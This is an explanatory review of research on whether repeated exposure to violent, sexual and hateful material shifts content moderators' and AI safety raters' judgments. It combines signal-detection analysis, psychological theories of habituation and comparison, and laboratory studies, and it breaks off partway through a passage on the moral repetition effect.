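# How repeated exposure to disturbing content affects the judgments of content moderators and AI safety raters

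## What moderators and safety raters decide, and what a shifted judgment means

Content moderators decide whether material posted online breaks a platform's rules or the law. Safety raters at AI companies label prompts and AI outputs as harmful or acceptable, and engineers use the labels to train or test AI systems. Both groups look at violence, sexual abuse, hatred and self-harm for months or years. Researchers have documented a good deal of trauma and burnout among them, but very few have measured whether the exposure also changes what moderators and raters decide. For example, a moderator in their third year might let through a video they would have removed in their first month, or remove one that once seemed harmless.

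Desensitization is a weaker emotional reaction to a kind of material after repeated exposure to it, and sensitization is a stronger one. A moderator or rater who becomes desensitized may or may not make more lenient decisions.

### The moderator's queue

A commercial moderator typically works through a queue of items that software has flagged or users have reported, and never speaks to the people who posted them. The moderator decides whether to delete each item, restrict it or leave it up, and sometimes rules on the whole account, according to *What is content moderation?* (2024), an explainer from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021), a literature review, cites an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide.

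Much of what moderators see is mundane (TBIJ, 2025). Gebrekidan (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a working day in *Unveiling*, based on interviews with eleven TikTok workers in London, conducted with a trade union's support. The workers estimated that around 3% of the 1,000 videos they saw in a day could be graphic, or about thirty videos. Other queues are far worse. Steiger's review mentions a company with one queue solely for violent and extremist material and another for child abuse. Exposure also varies a lot within a single firm. Of the 160 moderators Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed at one company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, 29% said they saw content they found distressing every day, but the most common answer was less than once a month.

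According to Spence and DeMarco, moderators take roughly 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift. TikTok first set its London moderators a target of 1,000 videos a day and later one of 172 an hour, or 21 seconds per video. They had to watch each video to the end, mostly at double speed, and had one minute to look up which guideline applied. That minute is nearly three times the average time allowed per video, so moderators could meet the target only if they didn't have to look up a guideline for most videos. Moderators take longer over some items, pausing, rewinding and zooming in to see what is happening.

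Moderators apply a written policy rather than judge whether something is upsetting. A policy may cover copyright, nudity, disinformation and murder, and it varies by platform, country and local law. It also changes often. One of Gebrekidan's interviewees complained that the goalposts moved every quarter.

Companies check moderators' decisions. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* page describes periodic checks and continuous coaching as laws, harms and policies change. At TikTok, a quality analyst decided when moderators disagreed about a post. Moderators there had to keep their accuracy above 90%, and lower accuracy meant lower pay. Three scores in a row below 90% could put a worker on a "performance improvement plan", which one former moderator described as a way of letting people go.

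Accuracy scores in such a system largely measure agreement with the analyst. At least one analyst in Gebrekidan's report had spent more than six months as a moderator before being promoted, and still reviewed graphic material. If moderators' and analysts' standards shifted in the same way, the scores would not show it.

### Safety raters and red teamers

Labelling data for AI looks much the same as moderation to the worker. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22, defines labelling as reviewing and sorting text, images, audio or video according to written guidelines, to help analyse data and train machine-learning models. Of the 51 moderators in the survey, 20 also did labelling. But a moderator's mistake leaves one post up or takes one down, while a mistaken label becomes part of the data a model learns from.

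The work of content moderators and AI safety raters increasingly overlaps. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta had shifted roughly half of its human moderation requests to large language models in 2025, and that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, which means an ordinary moderation decision can also serve as a training label.

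Red teamers do a different kind of work, trying to make an AI system produce harmful output so that the fault can be fixed. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks the task into steps. The worker takes on the persona of an adversary, such as a harasser, a racist or a sex trafficker, plans how that person might get past the safeguards, and then judges the system's output. The worker may first have to study how real harmful groups talk. The persona can also be innocent, such as a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

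Red teamers write some of the harmful material as well as read it. Some teams make this easier by providing lists of prompts, and one worker told Zhang and colleagues that it was a comfort not to have thought of the prompts personally. Red teamers may also rate the answers they elicit. In an early project at the AI company Anthropic, as Gillespie and colleagues recount, several hundred crowdworkers both probed a chatbot and rated how harmful its answers were. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes trying to get a vile answer may have reasons unrelated to desensitization for calling the result harmful, which makes red teamers' ratings harder to interpret than moderators' decisions.

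Exposure also varies by role. Red teamers in the AURA survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with disturbing content and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Across the whole sample, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week, and the median stretch was 3.5 hours. Only nine respondents did red teaming, so the figures for red teamers are rough.

### Four things that exposure could change

Exposure could change a worker's feelings, their rating of how bad an item is, their decision about what to do with it, or their health. A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others.

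Felt emotion is momentary disgust, fear or distress, which researchers measure with questionnaires or bodily signals. A severity rating is a judgment, on a scale, of how harmful, hateful or wrong an item is. The decision to remove or flag an item is a yes-or-no choice under a policy. Health includes secondary traumatic stress (symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, caused by exposure to other people's trauma) and burnout, which is exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work.

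If repeated exposure changes moderators' decisions, we should expect the change to show mainly in borderline items. A moderator who no longer flinches at footage of a beheading will still remove it if the policy bans all such footage. The policy is less clear about a cruel joke near the edge of a hate speech rule, so the moderator relies on how bad the joke seems. If its perceived severity falls from 6 to 4 on a ten-point scale, the joke may stay up. A plain call to murder would still be removed if its rating fell from 10 to 8. An experimenter who uses only extreme items could therefore easily miss an effect on decisions.

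Researchers have studied health more than any other outcome, but health alone is weak evidence about judgment. Spence and DeMarco measured distress, wellbeing, secondary trauma and coping styles, but did not ask their moderators to judge any posts. A moderator may be distressed and still apply the policy as well as before, or may start missing things without feeling distressed.

### Discriminability and the response criterion

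A moderator who misses more harmful items than before may have become worse at telling harmful from harmless, or may see the difference as well as ever but now want more evidence before deleting an item. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two explanations.

The theory assumes that every item gives the rater some impression of harm, represented as a point on a scale. These impressions are noisy, so a harmless still from a war film may look terrible and a coded slur may look innocuous. The rater flags any item that lands above a chosen point, called the response criterion or threshold, which is how much evidence of harm the rater requires. Discriminability is how well the rater tells harmful items from harmless ones, wherever the criterion lies. In the simplest model, it is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and harmless items, divided by the spread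 within each group.

In this example, a rater judges 10,000 items, 1,000 of them harmful. Apparent harm is normally distributed around 0 for harmless items and around 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so discriminability is 2. The table shows this rater's results at four criterion positions.

| Criterion | Harmful items caught | Harmful items missed | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy | Share of flags that are correct |
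|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 933 | 67 | 2,777 | 72% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 841 | 159 | 1,428 | 84% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 691 | 309 | 601 | 91% | 53% |
| 2.1 | 460 | 540 | 161 | 93% | 74% |

If a rater's criterion moves from 1.0 to 1.5, as it might when exposure has dulled them, the rater misses 150 more harmful items and makes 827 fewer wrongful flags. Because harmless items are nine times as common, the drop in wrongful flags outweighs the extra misses, and accuracy rises from 84% to 91%. A manager who looked at accuracy alone would see an improvement and reward it. If the audit sample had the same mix as the queue, this rater would fail a target like TikTok's 90% before the shift and meet it afterward. A rater whose criterion moved from 1.0 to 0.5 would catch 92 more harmful items, but their accuracy would fall to 72%.

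The problem gets worse if the rater tries to maximize accuracy. Accuracy is highest when the threshold for flagging is set where an item is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. With these curves, a harmful item is e^(2x − 2) times as likely as a harmless one to land at point x. Harmless items are nine times as common, so the best threshold is where that ratio equals 9, at x = 2.1. The rater is then right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for flagging nothing, but misses more than half of the harmful material.

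Some published measures also fail to count misses. According to Global Dating Insights' *Meta Moderation Shows Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Safety*, Meta reports "enforcement precision", the share of its takedowns that are correct, and says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the items posted worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. Both numbers improve when reviewers simply flag less. In the table, the share of flags that are correct doubles between the second row and the last, while the number of misses more than triples.

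To tell a shifted criterion from lost discriminability, an auditor needs both the fraction of harmful items caught and the fraction of harmless items wrongly flagged. The auditor converts each fraction to a distance in standard deviations and subtracts the second from the first. At a criterion of 1.0, the fractions are 84.1% and 15.9%, which give 1 and −1, a difference of 2. At 1.5, they are 69.1% and 6.7%, which give 0.5 and −1.5. The difference is still 2, so the rater distinguishes harmful from harmless items as well as before. A second rater's criterion stays at 1.0, but the average harmful item comes to look milder, at 1.5 instead of 2. This rater also catches 69.1% of harmful items but still wrongly flags 15.9% of harmless ones. Discriminability has fallen to 1.5, even though both raters miss the same share of harmful items.

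Meta did report both violations caught and mistakes made when it compared new AI systems with its own review teams. In early tests, Meta (2026) said, the systems caught twice as much violating adult solicitation and made over 60% fewer mistakes. A different criterion alone could not produce both gains on the same items, so if the company's figures hold, the systems are better at telling violating content from permitted content.

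These counts do not show whether the items look milder to the rater or the rater has become more tolerant. If every item, harmful or harmless, came to look half a point milder and the rater kept the criterion at 1.0, the results would match those of a rater who had raised the criterion to 1.5. The difference hardly matters to a platform's users, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether dulled emotion caused the shift.

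A higher criterion is sometimes right, because the best setting depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a wrongful removal. Few people would use the same criterion for child abuse images as for political satire. Repeated exposure is a concern because it might shift the criterion without anyone deciding to change it.

### Why exposure is hard to isolate

The obvious test is to compare experienced moderators with new ones, or to follow the same moderators over time and look for drift, a change in the label the same rater gives to equivalent items. But several other things also change with time on the job.

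Tiredness can also shift a rater's judgment. Steiger and colleagues report shifts of nine or ten hours, and a rater may judge differently at the end of such a day than in the morning, even if the content was all spam. Coaching and practice, on the other hand, should make an experienced moderator better at spotting coded language, and this gain could hide a loss caused by exposure.

Policy changes can also shift moderators' decisions. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that after Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, total removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as half, and wrongful takedowns fell by half. A researcher who had only the moderators' decisions from those months might mistake the drop in removals for mass desensitization.

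Changes in the mix of items may be the most awkward problem. TikTok used to send the most graphic videos first to moderators in countries such as Kenya, and the London moderators say they have seen harsher material since the company stopped doing this. One of them moved from videos in his home language to live streams, and then to live streams in English. Meta plans to hand "repetitive reviews of graphic content" to AI, and its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) leaves the most nuanced and complex cases to people. Harder cases will make human reviewers look worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones, even if the reviewers themselves haven't changed. A change in the share of harmful items is also enough to change a reviewer's score. The rater with a criterion of 1.5 is 91% accurate when a tenth of the queue is harmful and 81% accurate when half of it is.

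Finally, the people who stay are not a random sample of those who started. Some leave because the material hurts them. If the company also dismisses people for low accuracy, in a queue like the one in the table it will tend to keep the raters who flag less. The veterans will then look lenient even if no individual's judgment changed.

A researcher could rule out changes in policy and in the mix of content as explanations for a shifted judgment by slipping the same test items into the queue every few months and having them judged under the same rules. Tiredness and skill could still explain the shift. Random assignment to exposure would control for both if the comparison group did equally long and equally skilled work on harmless material. But it would be unethical to assign people to years of abuse images, so experimenters have mostly used much shorter exposure.

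## Why exposure might raise the threshold, lower it or leave it alone

Psychologists have several theories about repeated exposure, and depending on which is right, a content moderator's threshold could rise, fall or stay the same. Most of these theories come from research on animal reflexes, sensory ratings or everyday moral judgment, so applying them to content moderation takes some guesswork. They are still useful because they make different predictions about what else should change with the threshold and whether two weeks off would undo the change.

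### Habituation of emotion

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* (Poon and Young, 2006) lists properties of habituation that researchers have mostly confirmed in animals from worms to mammals. The response drops steeply at first and then levels off. It fades faster when the stimulus is frequent and more slowly when the stimulus is strong. The weakening carries over to similar stimuli, and the response recovers after a break.

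A weaker response leads to a more lenient decision only if it makes the moderator judge the act less harshly and that milder judgment leads the moderator to leave the post up. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron argue for the first step. They argue that repeatedly reading about the same wrongdoing dulls anger, and that people who feel less anger judge the act less harshly. The second step is an inference, and it should matter mainly for borderline posts.

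People habituate faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones, so a moderator should stop reacting to cruel jokes sooner than to killings. If habituation changes decisions at all, the change should appear first in decisions about mild material.

Habituation experiments usually repeat the same stimulus, while a moderator mostly sees new videos, so the dulling would have to spread across a whole category to affect the moderator's judgments. Pillai and colleagues expected some spread, at least between different descriptions of the same wrongdoing, but had not tested it.

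Emotional reactions to pictures also largely persist with repetition. *A case‐by‐case analysis of EPN and LPP components within a “one‐picture‐per‐emotion‐category” protocol* describes an experiment in which Schupp, Stockburger and colleagues showed 40 pictures 90 times each. An early brain response still separated emotional pictures from neutral ones about as well in the last block as in the first. In three other studies, a later brain response shrank with repetition but stayed larger for emotional pictures. Mastria, Ferrari and Codispoti (2017), in *Emotional Picture Perception*, point out that participants in such studies only looked at the pictures, which made emotion their most noticeable feature. Moderators may habituate differently because they have to make a decision about what they see.

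*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* applies a model in which some of the decline in response disappears with time and some depends on being in the same setting. If so, a moderator back from holiday should react more strongly than before the break but less strongly than a newcomer. The same moderator might feel little at work and still be upset by a similar video at home.

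### Comparison with other items

Ratings can fall even if feelings do not. The American psychologist Harry Helson proposed in his adaptation-level theory that people judge a stimulus against a kind of running average of what they have met before. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, replaces the average with two comparisons. As *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* explains, the judgment is a weighted average of where an item falls in the range and how it ranks:

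J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position, from 0 to 1, between the mildest and the worst item in the context. F is the share of the other items that rank below it, and w is the weight on range.

Suppose a moderator gives equal weight to an item's position in the range and its rank, and a cruel joke has an underlying harm of 5 out of 10. In a mild queue, the other items have harms of 0, 2, 3 and 10. The joke is halfway along the range and ranks above three of the four, so J is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.63. In a severe queue, the others have harms of 0, 8, 9 and 10. The joke is still halfway along the range but ranks above only one item, so J falls to about 0.38. Helson's theory also predicts a drop, because the average harm rises from 4 to 6.4. To separate the theories, an experimenter could keep the average and the range constant and change how many items rank below the joke.

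A single extreme item can have a large effect. If the moderator has seen only items with harms of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the joke is the worst item in the queue and J is 1. After one beheading video with a harm of 10, J drops to 0.65. The formula does not determine how long the video stays in the moderator's comparison set.

*Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence* (Rodríguez and Blanco, 2016) reports this kind of shift in 152 Spanish students. Each student sentenced four imaginary offenders and then a violent robber, for whom the law allowed 12 to 36 months. Students who had just judged more serious crimes gave the robber shorter sentences than those who had judged less serious ones. Anchoring, the error of carrying over the high or low numbers from earlier cases, would have had the opposite effect.

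Comparison can also change yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to the ones a moderator makes. *It's all relative* summarizes a study in which 100 people decided whether an imagined prosecutor had enough evidence to send three cases to trial. Those who had first seen weaker cases were more likely to say yes.

But people do not always judge an act less harshly after seeing a worse one. In the seven experiments of *Reluctance to Downplay*, with 6,075 American adults, people who judged a severe transgression and then a lesser one often condemned both equally, perhaps because they worried about seeming to excuse the lesser act. Moderators working through a queue make few explicit comparisons, so this worry may affect them less.

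Comparison can have the opposite effect when someone judges several acts together. In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), students rated pairs of misdeeds, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. The rating for a pair was closer to that of the worse act than a simple average would predict. One vile post might therefore make a whole account look worse, even if it also makes the next post look mild.

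Moderators may also give lower ratings because they are using the scale differently. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports nine experiments in which people could appear to rate a humiliating prank as at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. This pattern disappeared when the researchers gave them an explicit benchmark to rate against. This suggests testing moderators by giving them a fixed example to rate against. If their old ratings return, they were probably using the scale differently. The benchmark should help less if dulled emotion had changed how bad the items seemed to them.

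### Normalization

A moderator who often sees a certain kind of material, such as racist jokes, may conclude that it is common, then that many people accept it, and finally that it is not so bad. Pillai and colleagues found some support for this explanation, but more for the explanation that anger fades with repeated exposure.

In a preprint covering 2,562 people in the United States, Law, Wu and Capozzoli found that people judged disapproved behaviour less harshly when it was common. An act's prevalence also helped predict how harmful people thought it was, so normalization could affect harm ratings as well as moral blame.

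Software and users select the content in a moderator's queue because it looks bad, so the queue makes such content seem more common than it is. If normalization caused a shift in the moderator's threshold, telling them how rare the material is should reduce the shift, but it should do little to restore dulled anger. A holiday, by contrast, should do little to reverse normalization unless it changes what the moderator believes about other people.

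In practice, normalization is hard to separate from comparison. *Sentencing, severity, and social norms* reports a study of illegal software downloading in which people believed, on average, that 84% of others downloaded more than they did. How serious they thought their own downloading was depended on how they believed it compared with other people's, not on how much they downloaded. So beliefs about what others do can become part of the comparison set.

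### Hypervigilance, learned fear and salience

Repetition can also strengthen a response. In the "dual-process" theory of the physiologists Groves and Thompson, habituation and sensitization compete. *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* explains that sensitization tends to dominate early in a series of stimuli and habituation later. A new moderator might therefore be stricter at first and more lenient afterwards, though the theory describes single laboratory sessions and may not hold over months.

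Strong or painful stimuli are especially likely to sensitize. They can raise general arousal, which strengthens responses to other stimuli too. Poon and Young compare this to an injury that makes even a gentle touch hurt.

Hypervigilance, or persistent scanning for threat, is a longer-lasting problem. Red teamers have reported it, along with intrusive thoughts and other PTSD symptoms, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025). A hypervigilant moderator looks harder for danger, finds more signs that are ambiguous and may act on less evidence, which amounts to a lower threshold. Closer scrutiny could instead improve discriminability, for instance by helping the moderator notice a frightened child in the background of a video.

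Learned fear is more selective. In what psychologists call fear generalization, someone who has learned to fear one thing often fears similar things too, usually less strongly as the resemblance weakens. After watching a video of a stabbing in an ordinary kitchen, a moderator may feel alarm at the next kitchen video before anything has happened in it.

Learned fear could lead a moderator to remove more content without catching more harmful items. The rater in the earlier example had a criterion of 1.0. If fear makes only the harmless items look worse, by half a point, wrongful flags rise from 1,428 to 2,777. The rater still catches 841 harmful items, and discriminability falls from 2 to 1.5. Lowering the criterion to 0.5 instead would produce as many wrongful flags but catch more harmful items.

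Therapists use repeated exposure to reduce fear. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* traces research on emotional habituation back to systematic desensitization, a phobia treatment in which patients face what they fear in gradually stronger forms. Moderators don't see disturbing content in order of intensity, so the treatment's success is weak evidence that their work will calm them.

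Exposure could make moderators stricter without making them afraid. Pillai and colleagues note that repetition might make a wrongdoing stand out more or suggest that it is infamous, and either could make it seem worse. In the laboratory experiments they cite, repetition made people more lenient, but those participants were reading about misdeeds and had no reason to search for them.

### Decisions under a written rule

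A moderator's feelings and severity ratings could change without changing their decisions. If a policy bans all beheading footage, for example, the moderator only has to check whether the video shows a beheading.

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that people make moral judgments by sorting acts into categories. It predicts that they will judge typical examples of a category more consistently than atypical ones, regardless of how severe the examples seem. If moderators apply a policy in the same way, exposure should hardly affect their decisions on typical cases, and practice may make those decisions more reliable. Feelings could have more influence on their decisions in atypical cases.

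The wording of the rule matters because a ban on "gratuitous" violence requires the moderator to decide how much violence is too much, and dulled emotion or a queue of severe content could influence that decision. Rodríguez and Blanco's students had to sentence within legal limits, but earlier cases still affected the sentences they chose within those limits. A researcher could test how well rules protect decisions from the effects of exposure by giving the same moderators a specific rule for some items and a loose one for others. If exposure shifted only the decisions under the loose rule, the specific wording probably protected the others.

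### Numb and on guard at the same time

A moderator may become both desensitized and sensitized. People with PTSD, for example, can be emotionally numb and hypervigilant at the same time. The American diagnostic manual groups the symptoms of PTSD into intrusive memories, avoidance, negative changes in thinking and mood, and heightened arousal. Numbing, such as feeling detached from others or unable to feel love, counts as a change in mood, while hypervigilance counts as arousal. The diagnosis requires symptoms from all four groups, but not necessarily numbing or hypervigilance.

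A person can be both numb and hypervigilant because numbing mainly limits what they feel, especially warmth and pleasure, while hypervigilance affects what they pay attention to and how quickly they react. Someone who is constantly on guard may also become too exhausted to feel much, or may shut feelings out to keep memories away. These explanations may not apply to everyone. Dual-process theory allows for a similar combination, since a response to familiar material can fade while general arousal stays high.

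Such a moderator might barely react to the hundredth street fight but be alarmed by harmless clips that resemble the one video they cannot forget. They would then be too lenient with the fights and too strict with the harmless clips. If they removed 40 fewer fight videos and 40 more harmless clips, their overall removal rate would not change, and an auditor who checked only that rate would miss both errors.

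### Predictions for each mechanism

The italicized predictions in the table come from researchers or follow from the definition of the mechanism. The rest, including every entry on removal decisions and discriminability, are inferences about moderation.

| Mechanism | Felt emotion | Severity rating | Removal decision | Discriminability | Spread to unseen items | Recovery after time away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
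| Habituation | *Weaker* | *Milder* | Fewer borderline removals | Same if all items look equally milder; lower if harmful ones change most | *To items with shared features* | *Partial; some dulling returns with the setting* |
| Comparison with other items | No change needed | *Milder after severe items, harsher after mild ones* | Fewer removals after severe items | About the same | *To anything rated on the same scale* | Quick, once milder items replace severe ones |
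| Normalization | No change needed | *Milder for bad acts that seem common* | Fewer removals of common material | Lower if mainly harmful material comes to seem normal | To acts of the same kind | Little, unless beliefs about what is common change |
| Hypervigilance | More alarm | Harsher | More removals, both right and wrong | Same; higher if scrutiny finds real signs of harm | Broad | Slow |
| Fear generalization | *Fear of similar items* | Harsher for lookalikes | More wrongful removals | Lower | *By resemblance* | Slow |
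| Greater salience | *Stronger* | *Harsher* | More removals | Higher if the harm was easy to miss | To items with the same conspicuous feature | Unclear |
| Written rule | May change | May change | Same if the rule is specific | Same, or higher with practice | To any item the rule clearly covers | No change in decisions |

Habituation, comparison and normalization can all make severity ratings milder, so an experimenter who records only those ratings cannot tell them apart. Measuring emotion as well would help identify habituation. Giving participants an hour of mild material before the final ratings should largely remove a comparison effect, but should have much less effect on what they believe is normal.

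## Laboratory experiments with violence, sex, wrongdoing and pain

Psychologists have shown volunteers slasher films, pornography, headlines about corporate misconduct and faces in pain, and asked them to judge a victim, a film or an act. In most of these experiments, exposure made people somewhat more lenient. But the volunteers were mainly students, parents and online workers, who saw the material for only minutes or hours. Almost none had a policy to apply, so the results are better evidence about severity ratings than about removal decisions.

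### Films and mock rape trials

In a 1982 experiment, the media researchers Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant had men and women attend one session a week for six weeks. At each session, one group watched six pornographic films, a second watched three pornographic and three innocuous films, and a third watched only innocuous ones. The first group saw nearly five hours of pornography in total, all of it showing consenting adults. Three weeks after the last session, the participants joined what the researchers presented as a separate study for the American Bar Association, and recommended a prison term for a man who had raped a female hitchhiker. *Effects of Prolonged Consumption of Pornography* (Zillmann, 1986) reports that both men and women recommended shorter terms if they had watched a lot of pornography.

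The heavy viewers' bodily reactions had also faded, but this probably does not explain the shorter sentences. A week after the last session, their blood pressure rose less during scenes like those they had watched, and somewhat less during milder ones. Their reactions to sadomasochism and bestiality, which they had not seen, had not faded at all. Since the fading did not spread even to these other kinds of pornography, it seems unlikely to have spread to a rape case. The heavy viewers also overestimated how popular unusual sexual practices were among Americans, which suggests normalization.

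Weaver's 1986 dissertation, which Zillmann also describes, tested how different kinds of scene affected the sentence people gave a rapist. People who had watched women portrayed as sexually insatiable gave a sentence 37% shorter than people who had watched neutral scenes. Scenes of rape or of men terrorizing women shortened the sentence by 28%. Scenes of lovers having sex shortened it by 11%, which was not statistically significant. The films' message about women seems to have mattered more than the amount of sex in them. After the terror scenes, women punished the rapist harshly and men did not, so the same material may affect people differently depending on whether they identify with the victim.

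Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod (1984), in *The Effects of Multiple Exposures to Filmed Violence Against Women*, had men watch five violent films on consecutive days. By the last film, the men reported weaker negative emotions and perceived less violence and degradation. The researchers varied which film came first and which came last, so a milder final film does not explain the change. Compared with men who had not seen the films, the viewers also judged the victim in a subsequent mock rape trial to be less injured.

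*Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Violent and Sexually Degrading Depictions of Women* (Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod, 1988), a later study by the same team, compared violent and non-violent films. Men watched two or five slasher films, pornographic films or teenage sex comedies, then watched a re-enacted sexual assault trial two days after the last film. Those who had seen slasher films felt less sympathy for the victim in the trial. Watching five slasher films also reduced their empathy for rape victims in general, but watching two did not. The non-violent films had no detectable effect on either measure.

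In 1986, Zillmann gave a different account of what appears to be the same experiment. Citing a 1984 statement by Donnerstein, he wrote that non-violent pornography had desensitized men to rape victims more than anything else. The 1988 paper by Linz and his colleagues contradicts this and is the better source for their results.

The two groups of researchers also disagreed about whether films affect punishment. Linz found that they had little effect on the punishment participants recommended, as did Krafka in a similar experiment with women. Zillmann replied that their trials were ambiguous about whether a rape had occurred, whereas his hitchhiker case left no doubt. He also thought that rating every film for violence and degradation had made participants wary, and that answering questions about empathy before giving a verdict had made them more sympathetic to the victim. These objections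 are reasonable, but if a few questions about the victim are enough to remove the effect, it must be fairly fragile.

Critics of the original experiment suspected that participants had guessed the connection between the films and the trial, because the same experimenter ran both in the same building. Bryant repeated the study in 1986 and varied the experimenter and the building. Pornography still led to shorter sentences when both changed, but the effect was larger when both stayed the same, so guessing may account for part of the original result. The repeat is a useful check, but it is not an independent replication because Bryant was also one of the original researchers.

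### Dulled bodies and milder judgments

If dulled emotion causes milder judgments, the people whose reactions fade most should also become the most lenient. Linz, Donnerstein and Adams (1989) tested this with 63 male students in *Physiological Desensitization and Judgments About Female Victims of Violence*. They screened out men with high scores for hostility or psychoticism, so the results may not apply to people especially susceptible to violent films. Thirty-four of the students watched 90 minutes of scenes from slasher films, and the other 29 watched exciting but nonviolent scenes, such as footraces and soft-core sex. All then watched two five-minute clips in which a man attacked a woman.

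During the most violent 90 seconds of the first clip, heart rates averaged 72 beats a minute in the slasher group and 78 in the control group. The slasher group also rated the victims as less injured (29.6 against 31.9 on a combined scale, a difference of about half a standard deviation). But neither the strength of the men's heart-rate responses nor changes in their mood predicted how they judged the victims or attackers. Linz and his colleagues suggested that the men's definition of violence had changed instead, which would be closer to a comparison effect than to habituation.

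Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with desensitization. The slasher group felt as much sympathy for the victims as the control group did, and held the attackers more responsible. The groups differed on two of eight scales, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.037, but neither difference would be significant after a standard correction for eight tests.

Scores for hostility, anxiety and depression rose in the control group during the clips and did not rise significantly in the slasher group. This is weaker evidence of numbness than it seems, because the slasher group started higher on all three and still scored higher afterwards. Average hostility, for example, went from 8.1 to 10.7 in the control group and from 12.8 to 11.9 in the slasher group. Men who were already hostile and anxious may have had less room to react.

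In a 1995 experiment, Mullin and Linz tested whether the effects of watching sexually violent films fade. Three days after the last film, viewers felt less sympathy for victims of domestic violence, and rated their injuries as less severe, than people who had not watched the films. By the fifth day, the difference had disappeared. Zillmann and Bryant, by contrast, found that participants recommended shorter prison sentences even three weeks after their last session.

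Bodily reactions can take longer to return. Zillmann describes a 1971 study by Howard, Reifler and Liptzin in which young men had access to pornography in 15 sessions over three weeks. Their arousal at a sexual film fell and had only partly recovered eight weeks later. A moderator's judgments could therefore recover during a holiday before their feelings do, although nobody in these experiments had spent years looking at such material.

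### Parents who watched six scenes

In the film studies, participants judged a victim or a criminal's sentence, whereas moderators judge the material itself. The task in *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and colleagues, 2014) was closer to moderation. In that study, 1,000 American parents watched six short scenes of violence or sex in random order and said after each one how old a child should be to see the film.

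| Content | Minimum age after first scene | Minimum age after sixth scene |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9 years (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 17.0) | 13.9 years (13.7 to 14.1) |
| Sex | 17.2 years (17.0 to 17.4) | 14.0 years (13.7 to 14.3) |

A fall of three years is large, especially since the study took about 20 minutes and each scene was new. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Parents become less sensitive to violence and sex in movies, study finds* (2014), parents who had watched violence also became more accepting of sex, and those who had watched sex became more accepting of violence. The ages given by parents who had seen at least 11 films in the previous week fell furthest, from 16.6 years to 12. Romer thought that professional film raters might change in the same way.

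But the researchers had no comparison group of parents who rated six harmless scenes. Parents who had already given a cautious answer may have varied their later answers just to spread out their ratings, and because the ratings started at about 17, the age had little room to rise. Age limits are also only a rough guide to parents' feelings, since a parent can find a scene just as upsetting as before and still decide that a 14-year-old could cope with it.

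In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) also measured feelings. They randomly assigned 610 parents to watch four 90-second clips of gun violence that seemed either justified, such as a hero rescuing someone, or relatively unjustified. They cut blood and suffering from the clips to imitate films rated suitable for teenagers in the United States. After each clip, parents reported how upset they felt, how justified the violence was and what age limit they would set.

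The parents became more upset as they watched more clips, whether or not the violence seemed justified. But those who watched justified violence came to see it as more justified and became more willing to let children watch it. The minimum viewing age they set was about 0.85 years lower than the other parents' at the start, and the gap widened by about 0.08 years with each clip. The parents' initial view of whether the violence was justified predicted how quickly they became more lenient, but their emotions did not.

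In this study, leniency and distress rose together. The earlier three-year fall may therefore have had little to do with numbness, though the later films were different and contained no gore. A moderator who has become more lenient may likewise feel as upset as ever but see more excuses for what is on the screen. Asking moderators whether they feel numb would not reveal this change.

### The moral repetition effect

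People judge a wrongful act somewhat less harshly if they have read about it before, which psychologists call the moral repetition effect. Effron (2022) demonstrated this in *The Moral Repetition Effect* with seven experiments, in which 3,301 participants rated business misconduct, the sharing of fake news and everyday misdeeds. They rated acts they had read about a few minutes earlier as less unethical and less deserving of punishment than acts that were new to them.

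The effect is small, about 3 points on a 100-point scale in two of Effron's experiments. The standardized effect size in those experiments was dz = 0.25, where dz is the average difference between ratings of familiar and new acts, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the differences follow a normal curve, a dz of 0.25 means that about 60% of people rate familiar acts more leniently than new ones and about 40% rate them more harshly.

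Pillai and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts outside a single session. They texted 607 American adults five headlines a day for 15 days. Participants saw eight false headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby, between one and 15 times each. On day 16, they rated how unethical the acts in these headlines and eight new ones were. The repeated acts scored 79.4 out of 100 and the new ones 80.9 (dz = 0.12). Only three participants guessed that the study was about exposure and moral judgment, so the difference is unlikely to come from participants trying to please the researchers.

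Each extra viewing mattered less than the one before. The researchers' model is roughly

rating = 80.8 − 0.80 × ln(number of viewings)

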